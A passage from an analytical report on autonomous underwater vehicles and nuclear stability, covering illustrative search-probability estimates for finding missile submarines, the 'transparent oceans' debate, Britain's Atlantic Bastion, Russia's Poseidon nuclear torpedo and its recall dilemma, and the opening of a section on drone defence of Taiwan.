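| Attack | When to strike, in step with vehicles it may be unable to contact | Block the order, or keep one submarine out of reach |

Searchers find submerged submarines mainly by sound. Passive sonar only listens, so it does not reveal the searcher, but a single sensor gives the direction of a sound and little information about its distance. Active sonar sends out a pulse and times the echo, which also gives the distance. However, a submarine can hear the pulse from much farther away than the searcher can hear the echo, so it has time to move away. Magnetic sensors can detect a steel hull only within about a kilometre.

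Small vehicles detect sound poorly because their own machinery runs close to their microphones. Designers can reduce this noise by making the vehicle larger, but a larger hull meets more water resistance, which drains the battery sooner.

An attacker could in theory skip most of these tasks by attaching a beacon to each submarine in port. Stefanick considers this very unlikely to work. If a beacon were loud enough for the attacker to hear from a distance, the defender would hear it too, and underwater robots that inspect hulls could look for it.

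### An illustrative search estimate

A simple formula shows how much the size of the patrol area matters. The numbers are illustrative and do not describe any real fleet.

Suppose that *N* vehicles search an area *A* at random, and each detects any submarine within a distance *r*. A vehicle moving at speed *v* for a time *t* sweeps a strip 2*r* wide and *vt* long, which has an area of 2*rvt*. The vehicles do not coordinate, so they sometimes cover the same water twice. The chance that at least one of them passes within range of a particular submarine is then

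*P* = 1 − exp(−*N* × 2*rvt* / *A*).

A fleet of 100 vehicles that detect submarines within 5 kilometres and travel at 5 kilometres per hour for 30 days would sweep 3.6 million square kilometres, or 36,000 each. If the patrol area is 10 million square kilometres, about the size of Canada, the exponent is −0.36 and the chance of detection is about 30%. The chance is lower than 36% because the swept areas overlap.

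An attacker who wants to destroy the whole fleet has to find every submarine. If the chance of passing within range of any one submarine is 0.30, and the positions of the five submarines are independent, the chance of passing within range of all five is 0.30⁵, or about 0.25%.

| Detection range | Patrol area | One submarine | All five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 km | 10 million km² | 30% | 0.25% |
| 5 km | 1 million km² | 97% | 87% |
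| 1 km | 10 million km² | 7% | Below 0.001% |
| 1 km | 1 million km² | 51% | 4% |

With a detection range of 5 kilometres, the attacker would need about 1,270 vehicles in the larger area, or about 127 in the smaller one, to have a 95% chance of passing all five within 30 days.

Most of the assumptions favour the searcher. They include sensors that never miss a submarine within range or give a false alarm, and vehicles that nobody interferes with. Keeping 100 vehicles at work for a month would also require more than 400 in total, or a way to recharge them at sea, because the battery of the hypothetical vehicle described earlier lasts about a week at this speed. The formula does favour the submarine in one way, by treating it as stationary. If it also moved at 5 kilometres per hour in random directions, the vehicles would meet it more often, and the 30% would rise to about 37%.

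The figures for five submarines also depend on each one being found or missed independently of the others. If an attacker stole the patrol plans, or found a signal that every submarine in the class gives off, finding one would make it much easier to find the rest.

A country with only one missile submarine at sea lacks the protection of having several there. Britain normally keeps one on patrol and has no nuclear missiles on land, so the relevant figure in the table for an attacker trying to disarm it would be 30%, not 0.25%. The attacker would also have to destroy any other submarines in port.

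### Why a passing detection is not a track

The formula gives the chance that a vehicle passes near a submarine, but the vehicle must also recognise the submarine's sound. Software that can detect faint signals also reacts to noise. Stefanick describes an unavoidable trade-off in which less sensitive software misses quiet submarines and more sensitive software overwhelms operators with false alarms.

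If each of the 100 vehicles tests for a submarine once a minute, they will make 4.3 million tests in 30 days. If one test in 10,000 gives a false alarm, there will be about 430 false alarms. In the larger area, the vehicles would encounter the five submarines 1.8 times on average. Even if the software recognised every encounter, only about 0.4% of the alarms would be real submarines. The vehicles would have to investigate hundreds of alarms, using up battery each time, or their commanders would have to send aircraft.

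Even a real detection quickly loses its value. If the submarine moves off at 10 kilometres per hour in an unknown direction, after one hour it could be anywhere in a circle of about 300 square kilometres. After six hours the circle covers 11,000 square kilometres, and after a day about 180,000. If the vehicle has to surface to report the contact, much of that time may pass before anyone receives the report.

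Tracking requires a series of detections, which software joins into a path. Each new contact might be a known submarine, another submarine, or a fishing boat, and a few false alarms can line up into a convincing path that no submarine took. Stefanick notes that above a certain density of false alarms, tracking software can fail however much computing power it has. A navy can make this worse with decoys that play a recording of one of its own submarines in a loop.

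The alternative is to trail the submarine from close behind. A vehicle with passive sonar has to work out its distance from the submarine by manoeuvring and comparing the directions the sound comes from. This requires it to be more agile than the submarine, and over a long trail it also needs more speed and endurance. Crewed American attack submarines trailed noisier Soviet submarines during the Cold War, but an unmanned submarine that cruises at 5 knots is much less able to do this. If its target speeds up to 15 knots, the vehicle falls behind by about 18.5 kilometres an hour, and the target leaves a 5-kilometre listening range in about 16 minutes.

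A submarine makes more noise when it moves faster. Stefanick cites a Chinese naval study that estimated how well American sensors could detect Chinese submarines near the Miyako Strait, a passage between the East China Sea and the Pacific. A sonar towed behind a ship would detect a slow submarine at 1 to 6 kilometres and a fast one at 3 to 49 kilometres. The ranges are wide because detection depends strongly on water conditions. A submarine that sprints away from one vehicle may therefore reveal itself to another sensor.

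A group of vehicles could trail in relay, each handing the submarine over to the next before its battery runs out. Stefanick estimates how many vehicles this would take in an area of 10 million square kilometres. Because the submarine's route is not known in advance, a vehicle has to be within calling distance wherever a handover becomes necessary. If a call carries 10 kilometres, the attacker needs one vehicle for every 100 square kilometres, or about 100,000, plus more in transit and repair. Ten kilometres is a generous range for a vehicle that must avoid being heard, and at 3 kilometres the number would exceed one million.

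Better planning software could reduce these numbers by predicting the submarine's route and gathering vehicles ahead of it, leaving the rest of the ocean unpatrolled. But the submarine's commander can change course at random, as the aircraft did in the earlier game with two routes, and slow vehicles gathered in the wrong place cannot catch up.

### Sea Hunter, a trailing ship on the surface

DARPA tried to avoid the weaknesses of underwater vehicles by putting the pursuer on the surface. In 2010 it began a programme for an unmanned ship that would trail submarines continuously, and in 2016 it christened the result, a 40-metre vessel called Sea Hunter. A ship can run diesel engines, receive satellite signals and stay in radio contact. Sea Hunter was also supposed to follow its target openly, so it could use active sonar even though the submarine would hear it.

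Sea Hunter was intended to track quiet diesel-electric submarines, which have less endurance than nuclear-powered ones. Its planning software had to keep contact with the submarine while obeying the rules that prevent collisions with other ships. DARPA handed the vessel over to the Office of Naval Research in 2018, and it later sailed from California to Hawaii and back almost entirely without a crew. The voyage was good evidence that software could handle a long ocean passage, but not that Sea Hunter could keep track of a submarine trying to escape. The US Navy later used the ship mainly for wider experiments with unmanned vessels.

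An open trail would also alert the submarine's crew. In peacetime they could call for help or try to escape beneath layers of water that bend sound, and in war their navy could sink the trailing vessel. Stefanick expects unmanned surface vessels to be more useful for guarding a country's own submarines than for hunting others in waters that an enemy controls.

### The open ocean and protected bastions

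The United States relies on distance to protect its missile submarines. They can reach tens of millions of square kilometres of the Atlantic and Pacific, and they patrol largely without escorts. An opponent would fail to find them before it could trail them, so the US Navy does not have to commit many other ships to preventing trailing.

American allies lie close to Russia's and China's submarine bases, and allied sensors monitor the exits to the open ocean. Russian and Chinese submarines have also generally been easier to hear than American ones. Both countries therefore rely on bastions, which are seas near home that a navy guards so its missile submarines can patrol there. Russia's are the Barents and Kara Seas in the Arctic and the Sea of Okhotsk in the Pacific. China probably uses the South China Sea and the Yellow Sea, and perhaps parts of the East China Sea and the shallow Bohai Gulf.

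Long-range missiles allow submarines to strike distant targets from coastal waters. Stefanick reports an American assessment that China's JL-3 missile can reach the continental United States from Chinese coastal waters. *Reading China's Pacific Missile Test* (Alberque and Panda, 2026) reports that in 2026 China fired a submarine-launched ballistic missile into the open Pacific for the first time.

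A bastion is small enough to search, as the 97% in the table suggests, but searching it is slow. Stefanick imagines ten American attack submarines looking for five missile submarines in a bastion of 3 million square kilometres. Each missile submarine has its own patrol zone of 600,000 square kilometres, the Americans know the boundaries, and two attack submarines search each zone. The attack submarines move at 10 kilometres per hour and hear everything within 10 kilometres. If the missile submarines stood still, a systematic search would take 63 days. But they can move into water the searchers have already covered, so the searchers need about 180 days for a 95% chance of finding any given one.

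The chance of having found all five is about 10% after 60 days and only 77% after 180 days. These results assume that Russia or China does nothing to stop the search. The search would also take up 20 of the US Navy's roughly 50 attack submarines, ten against each country, and the navy would want them elsewhere in a war over Taiwan. This demand on the fleet is the best argument for using unmanned vehicles, which a navy could build in larger numbers and risk losing.

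The defenders would also be searching for the intruder, which may pass a hidden sensor on any day it spends in a bastion. If the intruder has a 1.6% chance per day of finding its target, roughly the rate in Stefanick's example, and the defender has a 3% chance per day of finding the intruder, the defender will succeed first about 65% of the time (3 divided by 4.6). If doubling the number of sensors doubles the defender's daily chance, this rises to 79%.

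A missile submarine can help expose a vessel trailing it by passing close to friendly sensors, since the vessel has to follow it into their range. Navies call this "delousing". It works against unmanned submarines as well as crewed ones, and requires little searching because the defender knows where to look.

Stefanick argues that unmanned vehicles suit the defender of a bastion much better than the attacker. The defender's vehicles have a short trip from port, can recharge at underwater stations, and can use active sonar because they don't need to hide. A fixed patrol in known waters is also far simpler for software to plan than a pursuit across an ocean. The maker of the Surrogat, a Russian design for a large unmanned submarine, says it can imitate a crewed submarine, lay a false trail and search with active sonar. Its advertised range is about 1,400 kilometres, but outsiders cannot confirm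 whether it works.

A submarine is most exposed at the start of its patrol, because an attacker waiting outside the port can begin trailing it without having to search for it. Unmanned submarines could also lay mines along its route. Stefanick considers minelaying a more plausible use for them than long trails, and recommends that the defender continuously survey the seabed near its ports for new objects. A missile submarine in port lacks even the protection of depth. *US Navy fears ballistic missile subs can be hit by drones* (Peck, 2026) reports that the US Navy is looking for better ways to protect its missile submarines and the shore bases that support them. After Novorossiysk and Spiderweb, a drone attack on these targets seems more plausible than a hunt for submarines across the Pacific.

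### The "transparent oceans" debate

The Australian National University's *Will science and technology make the oceans transparent* (2020) describes a study by a group at the university of whether stealthy nuclear forces would remain viable over the next 30 years. The group considered methods of both detecting submarines and evading detection. It concluded that in most circumstances the oceans were likely to become transparent by the 2050s, meaning that they would no longer hide submarines. This was a forecast by a panel of experts, not a demonstration that any existing system could track a submarine.

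The Center for Maritime Strategy's *Unmanned Vessels Threaten to Undermine the Sea-Based Deterrent* questions whether a navy can safely assume that its submarines will always stay ahead of unmanned vessels, when industry and rival states are improving those vessels so quickly. It also argues that export controls and similar measures probably would not stop their spread, since they did not stop the spread of aerial drones. An arms race between submarines that take years to build and cheap vehicles that change every few months would favour the vehicles, but only if they can track submarines, which requires keeping up with them.

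A 2025 article from City St George's, University of London, gives an earlier date, suggesting that sensors may make the oceans as transparent by the 2030s as radar made the skies. It describes a network of many transmitters and receivers on ships, aircraft and unmanned vessels, with AI combining their signals to calculate a submarine's position. Because the receivers are silent, a submarine's crew does not know where they are. But the transmitters are loud, and the whole network has to survive in the waters where the submarine patrols, which is much easier in a navy's own bastion than in an opponent's.

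China is building such a network. In *China's burgeoning undersea sensor net aims to turn the ocean transparent*, Graham and Singer describe a five-layer system, from the seabed to space, intended to cover the western Pacific. In joint anti-submarine drills in August 2025, Chinese and Russian forces linked their communications and shared data in real time on sea conditions and on air and sea tracks. The network could endanger American attack submarines that operate near China. It is a smaller problem for American missile submarines, which can stay thousands of kilometres away, and it helps protect China's own missile submarines.

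Sceptics argue that physics makes missile submarines hard to track. Gates (2016) argued in *Is the SSBN Deterrent Vulnerable to Autonomous Drones?* that the underwater environment limits how well drones can monitor them. Brookings' *AI below the waterline* (2026) accepts that the AI revolution is real but judges that, for now, physics keeps the seas "far from transparent".

Eli Sanchez, a nuclear security researcher at MIT, makes the most specific sceptical case by assessing the technologies one at a time. *Seeing Through “Transparent Oceans”* (Sanchez, 2026) finds that only one of them, AI that processes passive sonar signals, can improve detection. Sanchez considers it highly unlikely that a threat to missile submarines will appear in the coming decades. An earlier seminar summary, *Assessing the SSBN Detection Capabilities of Emerging Technologies*, explains why the other technologies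 fail. Quantum sensors and advanced acoustic sensors do not address the factors that currently limit detection, and lasers and space-based sensors would need advances far beyond anything that now looks plausible.

Stefanick's calculations help explain these verdicts. A submarine's magnetic field weakens with the cube of the distance, so a sensor eight times as sensitive only doubles the detection range, and the more sensitive sensor is also easier to fool with a decoy. Lasers cannot penetrate cloud, which covers the Taiwan Strait between half and nearly 80% of the time. Lisman (2019), in *Non-Acoustic Submarine Detection*, puts their current depth limit at 200 metres, although some researchers expect it to reach 500. Satellite radar works through cloud and can sometimes detect a submerged vessel's wake at the surface, but detection is much less likely if the vessel is slow and deep, as a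 missile submarine on patrol usually is.

AI should help with passive sonar. Submarine hunters have good sensors but struggle to sort through the data, which is too plentiful and messy for a human mind to manage, according to Sidharth Kaushal of the Royal United Services Institute in Breaking Defense's *Transparent Sea* (2024). Software can compare thousands of hours of recordings and detect a faint pattern that a tired operator would miss.

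Sanchez describes the resulting gain as incremental. To double the detection range from 5 to 10 kilometres in open water, where sound spreads in all directions, AI would have to pick out a signal only a quarter as strong. By the search formula, this would raise the chance of passing within range of one submarine in 10 million square kilometres from 30% to 51%, and of all five from 0.25% to about 4%. The search for all five would still usually fail, despite a 14-fold improvement. In 1 million square kilometres, the chance for all five would rise from 87% to over 99%. The same software therefore matters much more to a country whose submarines patrol a small area than to the United States.

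Defenders can use AI too, and Stefanick thinks they would benefit more. A fixed sensor in home waters records the same background noise for years, which gives engineers plenty of training data, while a vehicle that has just entered a foreign sea has no such record. AI could also produce more convincing decoys. But published systems still perform worse when the signal is weak compared with the noise, and nobody has thoroughly tested how well they work in changing conditions.

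The two sides disagree partly about dates. The ANU panel's forecast runs to the 2050s, while Stefanick's main claim covers about 20 years from 2025, so both could be right. Stefanick had finished most of the analysis by early 2024, before much of the recent progress in AI, but Sanchez and Brookings reached similar conclusions in 2026. Neither side can use the best evidence, because navies keep their real detection ranges secret. For the next decade or two, the sceptics have the stronger case because they explain which step would fail and why, while the forecasts of transparency rely mainly on many sensors improving together.

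### Atlantic Bastion

Britain is planning the kind of network that both sides of the debate have in mind. Atlantic Bastion, set out in the government's 2025 Strategic Defence Review, would use unmanned vessels, underwater sensors, warships and patrol aircraft to watch the North Atlantic for Russian submarines. It should also let Britain's missile submarines leave port safely, which matters a great deal because Britain usually has only one at sea.

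The plan requires relatively little autonomous planning, because a vehicle only has to patrol a set area, listen, and pass any contact to a ship or aircraft that does the trailing. This fits Stefanick's expectation that unmanned vehicles will first benefit defenders operating near home. But sensor networks are vulnerable too, and Stefanick notes that Russia has developed specialised means of disrupting Norway's undersea surveillance.

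Atlantic Bastion poses little direct danger to Russia's missile submarines as long as they stay in the Barents Sea, far to the north-east. It would mainly affect attack submarines on their way into the Atlantic. But Russian planners have to consider that Britain and its allies could move the same vehicles and software north. The network could therefore make Russia worry about its own second-strike force, even though it strengthens Britain's.

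### Can fear destabilise even if tracking fails?

Attempts to track submarines could do harm even when they fail, if Rickli and Johnson are right that mere belief in a threat can be destabilising. A government that thinks a rival is trailing its submarines might send more of them to sea early in a crisis or put its land-based missiles on higher alert. The rival could read either step as preparation for an attack.

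The Cold War offers a partial test, because the danger to Soviet missile submarines was real. Stefanick quotes Admiral David Jeremiah, a former commander of the US Pacific Fleet, who recalled being "very comfortable" that the United States could do something "quite serious" to them on short notice. According to the CIA, the Soviet Navy knew by the early 1970s of American proposals to trail its submarines. The Soviet Union responded to the danger by protecting its submarines in bastions, a large change in how it used its navy, but it did not start a nuclear war. Because it also had many missiles on land, it did not depend on its submarines alone, and a country with a smaller arsenal would have more reason to panic.

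Something similar may be happening now in the Arctic, where melting ice is making Russian waters more accessible. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *A Crown Jewel in Peril* (2026) interprets Russia's military build-up there as hiding nuclear vulnerability. If so, fear is already affecting arms-race stability, because Russia is adding forces to guard its submarines and its neighbours are responding.

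A crew that hears no pursuer may have none, or may have a very quiet one, so hearing nothing does little to dispel the fear of being trailed. Delousing, in which a submarine passes through a friendly sensor field to check for pursuers, provides better evidence. Suppose a navy thinks there is a 20% chance that its submarine is being trailed, and that each pass would reveal a pursuer half the time. After three passes with no contact, if the passes are independent, the probability falls to about 3%. Unmanned vehicles that guard a bastion can therefore improve crisis stability even if they never find an intruder, because they give the government reason to believe its submarines are not being trailed.

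How easily fear can spread also depends on the type of technology. Stefanick points out that a worldwide system of satellites and seabed sensors would be visible for years before it worked, so a rival could prepare decoys and jammers. AI for passive sonar can't be photographed. It is the only improvement that Sanchez considers real, but it is also the hardest for outsiders to measure, and a government that cannot measure it may assume the worst.

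Public statements can add to the worry. In 2018 the head of US Pacific Command told Congress that a Chinese submarine armed with nuclear missiles would be a capability that "must be countered". In 2020 Bradford Dismukes, a writer on naval strategy, reported that the US Navy was signaling that it was considering attacking Russian missile submarines in their bastions. Such hints might lead Russia and China to hold ships back to guard their submarines, which would help the United States in a conventional war. But the hints would also give both countries reason to see any unmanned submarine in those waters as part of a nuclear first strike.

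China's attack submarines and missile submarines use some of the same seas, so an American unmanned vehicle hunting attack submarines could encounter a missile submarine by accident. Stefanick quotes the China specialist David Logan, who suggests that the United States may have to give up some conventional advantage to lower the risk of nuclear use, for instance by limiting anti-submarine operations against Chinese missile submarines. Keep-out zones are one way to set such limits. The crew of a submarine that meets a missile submarine by accident can recognise the danger and withdraw, but an unmanned vehicle will withdraw only if its sensors can tell the two kinds of submarine apart and its designers have programmed it to withdraw.

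## Poseidon: an unmanned vehicle that carries a nuclear weapon

Russia's Poseidon is an unmanned submarine designed to carry a nuclear warhead to an enemy coast. It is meant to be part of a second-strike force, whereas vehicles that search for missile submarines might threaten one. It would have to cross an ocean without help, possibly after an attack had killed the people who launched it.

### A torpedo with a nuclear reactor

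Poseidon is 20 to 25 metres long and up to two metres across, so only specially built or converted submarines can carry it. Lemmer's brief for the Hertie School in Berlin, *Poseidon* (2022), gives a maximum depth of 1,000 metres and a likely top speed of 70 knots (130 kilometres per hour). Ordinary torpedoes reach about 50 knots.

A battery could not sustain such a speed. Because power rises with the cube of speed, the hypothetical battery-powered vehicle described earlier would need about 1.4 megawatts at 70 knots, which would drain its battery in less than five minutes, after about 9 kilometres. A reactor removes this limit but makes noise. An analyst quoted in Warrior Maven's *Just How Much of a Threat Is Russia's Status-6 Nuclear Torpedo?* expects Poseidon to be at least as noisy as a submarine, because Poseidon has no room for sound-proofing.

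Most experts put the warhead at about two megatons, according to Lemmer, although some Russian media have claimed 100 or more. A 1996 American study found that only about 5% of the energy of an explosion in shallow water goes into waves, so the popular idea that the weapon would drown a coast under a giant wave is doubtful. Besides the blast, radioactive fallout would be a more serious danger.

President Vladimir Putin presented Poseidon in March 2018 as a response to American missile defences. Those defences are designed to intercept warheads that arrive through space, and Poseidon avoids them by travelling underwater. Russia's defence ministry has also described it as a weapon against aircraft carriers and the ships around them.

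### What outsiders can confirm

Russian television first revealed the weapon publicly in November 2015, when it showed a briefing slide that called it Status-6. Most Western observers took this to be a deliberate leak. Since then, the best evidence for the weapon has been its supporting equipment. Lemmer reports that satellite images from August 2021 show its launch tubes at the Severodvinsk naval base. In November 2025, Russia launched the Khabarovsk, a submarine built to carry "robotic systems", according to Janes' *Russia launches submarine Khabarovsk made for robotic systems* (2025).

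On 29 October 2025 Putin announced that a submarine had released a Poseidon the day before. According to Liang and Karamitsu (2025), in *Russia Tests Nuclear-Powered Cruise Missile, Torpedo*, a booster pushed it clear, and then its reactor started and drove it "for a certain duration". The Associated Press (2025) reported that Putin called the test a "huge success" and said that nothing could intercept the weapon. Janes describes the event more modestly as a separation trial, which tests whether a weapon can safely leave the vessel carrying it. Putin's account gives no distance, speed or route, so even if it is accurate, the test is not evidence that Poseidon can navigate across an ocean.

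Nine months later, on 26 July 2026, Putin said that the weapon was in its final stage and that Russia was moving towards putting it on combat duty (Petrov, *The Poseidon Unmanned Underwater Vehicle Will Soon Go on Combat Duty*, 2026). The head of the Russian navy said the same day that the fleet already had a submarine able to carry it (Rossiyskaya Gazeta, 2026). This was probably the Belgorod, a converted older design, because the Khabarovsk began its sea trials only in August. Russian experts told the newspaper Izvestia that they expect the first Poseidons to be on duty before 2030, according to ifeng's *Nuclear Warhead Plus Nuclear Power* (2026).

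Outsiders can therefore confirm that Russia has spent heavily on the project and built submarines for it, but not how fast the weapon is, how reliable its reactor is or what its software can do.

North Korea claims to have a similar weapon, a nuclear-capable underwater drone called the Haeil. O'Connor reports that North Korea announced a test of the drone in January 2024, about six months after first showing it at a parade. The public evidence for the Haeil is weaker than for Poseidon because it consists mainly of North Korea's own announcements and displays.

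### How much planning the voyage needs

The usual argument that Poseidon needs AI comes from *How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?*, a 2018 report by Geist and Lohn for the American research organisation RAND. In their account, a submarine in the Russian Arctic launches the vehicle, which crosses the ocean at perhaps 100 kilometres per hour, finds its own way around anti-submarine defences and explodes at the American coast. They write that because communication under water is so difficult, the vehicle would need a degree of autonomy that AI had only recently made possible.

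Communicating with Poseidon is difficult, but that does not show how much the vehicle plans. Geist and Lohn support the claim that it uses AI with Russian press articles. According to one, Poseidon will attack along "otherwise unreachable routes". The Russian press has an obvious reason to exaggerate.

Much of the voyage could follow a fixed route, because a coastal city does not move and naval staff could spend years choosing a path to it. The vehicle would then mainly have to hold its depth, avoid the seabed and correct its position. Following the route and doing these tasks requires automation, but not autonomous planning. Correcting its position is the hardest task. On a voyage of 8,000 kilometres, a constant heading error of one degree would put the vehicle about 140 kilometres off course, too far for even a two-megaton warhead to destroy its target. The vehicle could correct the error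 by comparing the seabed with a stored map. *Countering Russian Poseidon Torpedo* (Sutton, 2018) suggests that navigation without satellites may be one of the weapon's purposes, because Russia might have lost its satellites by the time it needed to retaliate.

The vehicle needs to plan for itself if it has to respond to pursuers, and how often it has to do so depends on its speed. At 70 knots it would cover the 8,000 kilometres in about two and a half days. Its own noise would probably drown out the sound of any pursuer, but few weapons could catch it, so it could stay on its route. At 10 knots it would be quieter and could listen better, but the voyage would take 18 days and any warship could overtake it. A slow Poseidon would therefore benefit more from software that can detect a threat and choose another route.

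An attack on aircraft carriers would demand even more of the vehicle, because the target moves. Poseidon would have to receive updates from Russia or follow the ships with its own passive sonar. Lemmer notes that neither is easy without risking detection, and some analysts doubt that Poseidon can do it. On the public evidence, Poseidon could be a very large torpedo with preprogrammed instructions and good navigation. Lemmer leaves open whether it is instead a vehicle that could roam the oceans for months awaiting an order.

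### Who decides to launch, and who decides afterwards

However autonomous Poseidon is, a human can still decide whether to launch it, and nothing public suggests that its software could order its own launch. But a launch order leaves more decisions open than it does for a missile, which reaches the United States from Russia in about 40 minutes. Poseidon's voyage would take days or weeks, and humans may be unable to make some of the decisions that come up along the way.

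| Decision | When it arises | Who or what could make it |
|---|---|---|
| Launch | Before departure | Russia's leaders, through the carrier's crew |
| Route around known defences | Before departure | Naval staff |
| Response to a pursuer | At sea, perhaps within minutes | Software |
| Whether to go on after a fault | At sea | Software |
| Whether to turn back | Any time after launch | Russia's leaders, if the vehicle can receive an order |
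| Detonation | On arrival | Software, unless the weapon has to wait for a final order |

It is not publicly known whether Russia could recall a Poseidon. Nobody can recall a ballistic missile, but a war is much more likely to end, or a government to discover a mistake, during a Poseidon's journey of two and a half days than during a missile's 40-minute flight. Bombers take hours to arrive, but their crews can be ordered to turn round.

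Engineers could give Poseidon a way to receive a recall order, but every version has drawbacks. Radio signals that reach a few tens of metres down cannot reach a vehicle at 1,000 metres, so it would have to rise at set times to listen, which would make it easier to find. An opponent who learned to imitate the recall signal could also turn the weapon back.

Deciding what the vehicle should do when it receives no signal is harder still. If it carries on unless Russia cancels the attack, a vehicle with a broken receiver could destroy a city after a ceasefire. If it explodes only after receiving a final order near the coast, a broken receiver is harmless, but an enemy who destroys Russia's command posts also disarms every Poseidon at sea, and the weapon is meant to survive such an attack. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green, 2019) describes this as the "always-never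 dilemma". Nuclear forces must always work when a leader orders an attack and never work otherwise, and a design that improves one tends to worsen the other.

How a state resolves the dilemma may depend on how secure it feels. Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green expect countries that worry about their retaliatory forces to accept more risk from automation. The United States, which worries less, has been cautious. In 2016 the general in charge of its nuclear bombers said he wanted a human aboard the new B-21. Russia's and North Korea's projects fit the theory, but two cases, one of them poorly documented, cannot establish it. Several nuclear powers have pledged to keep humans in control of nuclear use, but *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* (Su, Wan and colleagues, 2025) finds that states have not defined which actions this covers. A government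 could keep such a pledge by having a human make the launch decision, and still leave everything in the lower half of the table to software.

### How Poseidon could make a first strike less likely

The main argument that Poseidon is stabilising starts from Russia's fear of a disarming strike. In such a strike, the United States would destroy most of Russia's nuclear weapons, perhaps with precise conventional missiles, and American missile defences would stop the few that Russia fired back. If Russian leaders believe this could happen, they have a reason to fire early in a crisis. A weapon that could still destroy American cities after such an attack removes that reason.

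The Soviet Union seems to have used automation for a similar purpose. Its Perimeter system, also called the "dead hand", would have passed launch authority to officers in a bunker if sensors detected nuclear explosions and the system had lost contact with the military leadership. The Soviet Union kept the system secret, which makes little sense if it was meant to deter the Americans. According to former Soviet officers, its purpose was to calm Soviet leaders, who would feel less pressure to use their weapons before losing them.

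Poseidon is also poorly suited to starting a war, because it is slower than a missile and cannot reach missile silos far inland. Geist and Lohn think Russia probably conceived it as a last resort for retaliation. Western observers instead saw it as a "cobalt bomb", a weapon designed to make large areas uninhabitable through fallout, as in the film *Dr. Strangelove*.

### Did Russia need it?

Russia already has hundreds of missiles in silos, on trucks and aboard submarines. A rough calculation shows how well American forces would have to perform to stop them. Suppose, for illustration, that Russia has 1,500 warheads ready for use:

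| Destroyed in the first strike | Intercepted afterwards | Warheads that arrive |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 50% | 75 |
| 90% | 90% | 15 |
| 99% | 90% | 1 or 2 |
| 99% | 99% | Probably none |

Even 15 warheads could kill millions of people, so Poseidon adds much to deterrence only if both the attack and the defence work almost perfectly. James Mattis, then US defence secretary, said in 2018 that Poseidon would not change the strategic balance because Russia could already hit American cities. Starchak (2026) reports in *Russia’s Latest Weapons Have Left Strategic Stability on the Brink of Collapse* that many Russian and American experts also argued that missile defence could not significantly weaken Russia's arsenal. Even if Russia wanted more insurance, improving its existing missiles would have been "infinitely cheaper", according to the analyst Michael Kofman, quoted by Lemmer.

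The best argument for Poseidon is that Russia has to plan for future missile defences as well as current ones. The US National Defense University's *Strategic Assessment 2025* (2025) argues that Golden Dome, the planned American missile shield, could put Russia's and China's secure second-strike forces at risk, at least for a time, whether or not it succeeds. Poseidon would be a reasonable hedge if such a shield ever worked well.

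Poseidon is a better hedge against missile defence than against a first strike. Each crewed carrier submarine holds about six Poseidons, so an attacker who sinks it before launch destroys them all. Russia will have only a few of these carriers. Destroying nearly all of Russia's ordinary missile submarines would be very hard in the near future, but an enemy able to do that could probably find the carriers as well. ifeng's experts expect Russia to build more carriers so that one is always at sea. Lemmer mentions rumours of another solution, a version that waits on the seabed without a submarine.

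Starchak finds that Russian leaders believe the new weapons have given them an advantage, and that they have become less willing to negotiate. This suggests that Poseidon is not reassuring Russia, which might otherwise have become more relaxed about its other forces or about arms control. The evidence is not conclusive, because Poseidon is not yet on duty and relations have worsened for many other reasons, above all the war in Ukraine.

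### Intent, accidents and the missing treaty

Geist and Lohn distinguish two kinds of stability that conflict with each other. The threat of massive, automatic retaliation is the best way to deter an attack that comes without warning. But in a crisis, when both sides move their forces to send signals, the same threat is "a recipe for disaster" because a misunderstanding can trigger the retaliation.

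Suppose the US Navy detects a Poseidon 1,000 kilometres from New York during a confrontation over the Baltic states. At full speed it would arrive in less than eight hours. It could be attacking, on a test, or waiting for orders. It might also be carrying a conventional warhead, which Starchak notes is possible. If the Navy sinks it, Russia may think that the United States has begun destroying its nuclear forces. If the Navy waits, it may lose the chance, because it has no good defence against such a fast torpedo, according to the analyst in Warrior Maven.

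A Poseidon launch is harder to interpret if the weapon can wait at sea. Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green point out that if a weapon can loiter before it receives permission to strike, its launch does not necessarily mean that an attack is under way. Loitering also gives leaders more time. According to ifeng, the military expert Dmitry Boltenkov told Izvestia that Poseidon could wait somewhere in the ocean and start when it receives a signal. If it waited near an American naval base, its slowness would no longer make it a poor weapon for surprise attack. Joshua Portzer, a US Navy officer whom Lemmer cites, has argued that it could cripple the fleet by striking Norfolk or San Diego without warning. The effect on stability therefore depends heavily on where Russia keeps the weapon, which outsiders may not know.

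Failures are also more dangerous so far from any supervisor. In 2007 a software fault caused eight American F-22 fighters to lose their navigation and some of their communications when they crossed the international date line. The F-22s had pilots aboard, but a Poseidon has no crew to take over. A fault could leave it drifting with a nuclear warhead and a running reactor, or send it into another country's waters. Any fighting that followed would be accidental escalation, but the other country might not believe the fault was an accident. The reactor is a hazard even in peacetime, since a vehicle this small has little room for radiation shielding.

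Treaties do little to reduce these dangers. New START expired in February 2026. Even before that, Starchak writes, no agreement covered Poseidon, and Russia's foreign ministry says it does not have to announce Poseidon tests in advance, though it does announce tests of intercontinental missiles. An unannounced test could look like the start of an attack. The 1972 treaty on seabed weapons is a partial exception, Sutton notes. It bans placing nuclear weapons on the seabed beyond a coastal zone, so it could rule out a Poseidon that waits on the ocean floor, but not one that travels or hovers above it.

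The weapon is already affecting arms-race stability. Starchak reports that Americans are discussing nuclear-powered underwater drones of their own, and that conservative experts want to resume nuclear testing and expand the US arsenal. Vladimir Dvorkin, a retired Russian general, thinks a future treaty is very unlikely to cover Poseidon unless the United States builds something comparable. If a treaty did cover it, satellites could count the large submarines that carry the weapons, but they could not show whether a Poseidon would turn back when ordered to.

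## Drones as a defence of Taiwan

Taiwan's drones would deter by denial, unlike Poseidon, which is meant to deter by punishment. China says it will unify with Taiwan by force if necessary. To invade, its armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), would have to carry tens of thousands of soldiers across a strait about 170 kilometres wide. If thousands of cheap unmanned vehicles could cripple enough of the ships, Beijing might expect an invasion to fail and not attempt it. The vehicles would need autonomy because China would try to jam every link between them and their operators.

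### The "hellscape"

Admiral Samuel Paparo, who commands American forces in the Indo-Pacific, named the idea "hellscape" in June 2024. The Atlantic Council's *Aquatic Tiger* (2026) quotes his plan to turn the Taiwan Strait into an "unmanned hellscape" and make Chinese forces "utterly miserable for a month", which would buy time for other American forces to act.

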